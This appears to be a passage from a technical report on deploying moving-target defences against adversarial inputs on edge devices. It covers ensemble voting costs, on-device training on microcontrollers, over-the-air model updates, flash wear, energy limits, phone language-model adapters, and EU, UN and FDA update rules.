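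The device used an average of 3.08 models when it needed only a majority and 8.37 when it needed unanimity. These runs took about 20% and 50%, respectively, of the time needed to run all 20 at once. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, early stopping lowered accuracy on ordinary road signs by about 0.1 points and the successful defence rate by 2.2 points.

The average of 8.37 models per test combines two very different cases. In 68% of the tests, the first three models agreed and the device stopped. In nearly all the rest, it must have run all 20, because a single disagreement rules out unanimity. A car maker therefore has to allow time for 20 models, and an attacker can trigger the slow case with any sign that makes the models disagree.

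Stopping at a majority saves more time but loses much of the benefit of a large vote. Suppose an altered sign makes 6 of the 20 models give the same wrong answer and the other 14 answer correctly. The full vote is always right. But three models picked at random include at least two of the misled ones 20% of the time, and the device then accepts the wrong answer. If all three must agree, the device accepts the wrong answer less than 2% of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore seems worth the time needed to run five more models on average.

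### Training on a microcontroller

Training needs much more memory than running a model, because the device has to keep the intermediate results of every layer until it has worked out how to adjust the weights. In 2022, Lin and colleagues at MIT showed that a microcontroller could train an image classifier in less than 256 KB. Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*, describe three techniques behind that line of work:

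- Gradient scaling corrects for a mismatch that arises when the weights are 8-bit integers. On a collection of car photographs, it raised accuracy from 31.2% to 55.2%, close to the 56.7% reached with 32-bit numbers.
- Sparse updating changes only the layers and weights that matter most for accuracy, so the device doesn't need to store what the others would require.
- A specialised compiler plans the whole calculation in advance, removes unused steps and reorders the rest to free memory sooner.

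Together, they cut the memory for training one network from 2,939 KB to 141 KB and the time per image from 8.5 seconds to 0.37, without lowering its peak accuracy.

More recent work has trained other kinds of model on the device. *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025) describes retraining a model that estimates distances from a single picture. Retraining took 2.56 MB of memory, but the chip had only 1.5 MB of its own, so the rest went into a separate memory chip. In *TrainDeeploy*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision transformer with 280,000 weights at up to 11 images a second, on a simulated low-power chip with a built-in accelerator. Training a small adapter instead of the weights themselves cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 15 but reduced working memory by only 23%, because the intermediate results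 take up the same space either way.

A hobbyist board can train a simpler network. In *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, Ellis (2026) trained a network of 20,595 weights from scratch in about nine minutes, on a board that costs $15 to $40 and has 8 MB of extra memory. The network learned to distinguish a blank page, a cup and a pen from about 30 pictures of each. By default, the program sets aside only three pictures per class for testing, so a model that got all nine right could still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Ellis designed the system for teaching, and at startup it loads a weights file from the memory card, if there is one, instead of the weights built into the program. A commercial product would have to check that file's signature.

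The table gives the estimated training time for one fork model at these speeds, assuming 12 passes through the 34,799 road-sign images that Song and colleagues used. The speeds come from different networks, so the estimates are only rough.

| Device and method | Time per fork model |
|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Xavier, as measured | 2 minutes |
| Simulated low-power chip with accelerator | 11 hours |
| Microcontroller, all three techniques | 43 hours |
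| Microcontroller, ordinary training | 41 days |

Storage is an even bigger obstacle, because the uncompressed images take up 107 MB, at least 50 times what the example microcontrollers can store. A device could instead retrain with very few images. In the Sardino tests, Song and colleagues also tried adapting a base model with seven images per class, which took 22 minutes for 20 models on the Xavier. Seven images for each of 43 signs take up less than 1 MB, and a microcontroller using all three techniques could make 12 passes through them in about 22 minutes.

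Accuracy would probably fall. In the TrainDeeploy study, fully retraining the model for satellite pictures with 50 examples per class gave 65% accuracy, compared with 94% for training from scratch on the full collection. That task was harder than restoring a disturbed copy of a model already trained to recognise the signs, so the drop in accuracy here might be much smaller.

Techniques that save memory also make successive models more alike. DeepMTD perturbs every weight, but a device that can retrain only a few layers must leave most weights unchanged, so attacks on the old model are likely to work on the new one more often. A weight generator may suit such devices better, as Ryan and colleagues proposed. For a network the size of the one Ellis trained, a generator of Sardino's design would have about 1.3 million weights, which would take up about 1.3 MB at 8 bits each. How accurate such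 a generator would be after rounding to 8 bits is an open question.

### Sending and storing the new model

If the device can't make its own model, the maker has to send one, and a small device may have trouble storing it. One device in *Energy-aware Incremental OTA Update for Flash-based Batteryless IoT Devices* (2024) has 128 KB of flash storage and 8 KB of working memory. One test update is 56,210 bytes of new weights. Two copies would fill 86% of the flash, leaving about 18 KB for other software. The update is nearly seven times the size of the working memory, so the device has to write it to flash in pieces as it arrives.

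Sending only the changed weights can save radio time, but each one needs an address to tell the device where it goes. In a model of 100,000 8-bit weights, an address takes 17 bits, so each change takes 25 bits. A list of changes is therefore shorter than the whole model only if fewer than about a third of the weights change. Retraining usually changes nearly all of them, which suits a moving-target defence. If the device has a weight generator, the maker can instead send a secret 16-byte random seed or let the device choose its own.

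A partial update can wear the flash as much as a full one. Flash can change individual bits in only one direction, and the device must erase a whole block, often 4 KB, to change them back. A 100 KB model fills 25 such blocks. If an update changes 1% of the weights, scattered at random, each block contains about 40 of them and the device has to erase all 25. Changing one complete layer causes less wear, because its weights are stored together.

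Each block of flash in a microcontroller typically withstands about 10,000 erasures. Erasing and writing flash also take a lot of energy. Liu, Lv and colleagues identify this as a reason updates are hard for devices powered by sunlight or vibration (*Light Flash Write for Efficient Firmware Update on Energy-harvesting IoT Devices*).

### When the power fails halfway

Devices that harvest their own energy may lose power many times during one update. If the update system keeps the incoming data only in working memory, it must start again after each interruption. Raghuwanshi and colleagues compare two systems updating LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. FLoRa needed about 67.5 millijoules to restart after an interruption, while the other system, which saves its progress before the power runs out, needed about 2.5 millijoules.

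This can determine whether the update finishes. With a 10-millifarad capacitor as the energy store, the second system completed the update in 1.35 seconds, but FLoRa never finished. At 3.3 volts, a common level for such chips, that capacitor holds 54 millijoules, less than FLoRa needed for a single restart.

Restarting the device to install an update also uses energy. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare three approaches in *AERO*. A whole-image update replaces all the software, often by writing the new version to a spare bank of flash and switching to it. An incremental update sends only the differences, but the device still restarts. A live update changes the software while it runs, which avoids the restart but can leave old and new parts running together.

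A neural network with layers from two different models may give worthless answers. AERO prevents this by identifying tasks that depend on one another and updating the whole group before any of them can start. It saves its progress in permanent memory and updates the tasks in gaps between the device's normal work. It was tested in simulations using recorded solar power.

### How often could a sensor change its model?

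Suppose a battery-powered sensor runs a 100 KB classifier, and the maker sends a complete new one for each update. The sensor uses a long-range radio at 5.5 kilobits a second, so a model takes 145 seconds to send. European rules let transmitters operate only 1% of the time on many of the frequencies these radios use, so delivery takes about four hours.

We assume that each flash block can be erased 10,000 times, that the device alternates between two model slots, and that it has a working life of ten years. We also assume that it runs on a coin cell holding 2,430 joules, which has to last two years, with a tenth of that energy set aside for receiving models. A receiver that draws 35 milliwatts uses about 5 joules per model if it sleeps between packets.

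| What sets the limit | Shortest renewal period |
|---|---|
| Radio time, same model for every sensor | 4 hours |
| Flash wear | 4.4 hours |
| Battery | 15 days |
| Radio time, different model for each of 100 sensors | 17 days |

The battery limits updates far more than flash wear does here, even without counting the energy used to write the flash. Giving every sensor its own model also takes more radio time, because the transmitter can't send one model to all of them at once. A maker might save radio time by broadcasting each new model and having each sensor vary its copy using its own random numbers, if the sensor can do that without losing accuracy.

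On a mains-powered sensor with Wi-Fi, the battery and radio limits disappear and flash wear becomes the main limit. A new model every five hours is still more than most makers would need, because an attacker may take days to build an attack.

### Replacing part of a phone's language model

Phones have plenty of storage, but their language models are much larger. A language model with two billion weights, stored in 4 bits each, takes up 1 GB and downloads in under three minutes on a 50-megabit-per-second connection. But replacing it every week would use 52 GB of data a year per phone and require another gigabyte of storage for the second copy.

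An adapter is far smaller. To each weight matrix *W*, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*(new) = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 32,768, which is 128 times fewer. Adapting every matrix of the two-billion-weight model this way would take about 31 MB in 16-bit numbers, and weekly replacement would use 1.6 GB a year. At that size, a maker could send every phone a different adapter, which would be impractical if each phone needed its own gigabyte of data.

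Replacing only the adapter is probably a weaker defence than replacing the whole model. The base model stays on the phone for months, so an attacker can study it and look for inputs that work with any adapter. In the robot experiments with fine-tuned models, attacks partly carried over to the original model. Perhaps the best compromise is to change the adapter often and the base model occasionally.

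### Approval rules for a changing model

In addition to the hardware limits, regulations may restrict how often a manufacturer is allowed to change a device's model. Three sets of rules cover most of the devices discussed here.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers connected products such as phones, cameras and sensors. It excludes cars and medical devices that have their own approval rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and send a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

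From then on, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay for a support period of normally at least five years. Where appropriate, products must install security updates automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Designers of a moving-target defence therefore can't assume that every device has the latest model. Where feasible, manufacturers must keep security updates separate from new features. A model retrained on the same data would fit that rule better than one that also learns to recognise new objects.

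A change that alters a product's intended purpose, or affects its compliance with the security requirements, can require a new assessment. Security updates that reduce risk without changing the purpose generally don't count as such a change, so a maker should be able to replace the weights routinely without one. But each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. Read literally, this rule would require a maker who releases a model every week to keep hundreds of retired models available, where attackers could collect them.

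UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates for vehicles. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing updates and must renew the certificate every three years. Before each update, they must check whether it affects any system that needed approval and, if so, whether they need to extend that approval. Vehicles must also have enough power to complete an update, and must return to the previous version or a safe state if it fails.

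These rules can apply to a road-sign classifier. Since July 2024, all new cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit and often reads the limit from signs. A manufacturer could probably release a new model every few months under these rules. Giving each car a different model is harder, because the manufacturer must keep a register of approved software versions, with data such as hashes to check each one.

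A model that the car generates itself would not appear in that register. The manufacturer might argue that the weight generator is the approved software and that the models are temporary results, like other values the car computes while driving. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, which gives that argument some support. But an approval authority would still want evidence that every model the generator could produce is safe, and testing a sample of them can provide only limited evidence of that.

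The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the rules best suited to a changing model. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

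A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the pass marks for the tests. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The guidance allows automatic changes and changes that differ between devices, so a heart monitor that renews its own model might qualify. Its plan could specify new random weights with the same architecture and training data, and a test that each model must pass before use. A design like Sardino's replaces its classifiers too quickly to test them, so it would have more difficulty meeting the requirement to validate each change unless the manufacturer slowed it down.
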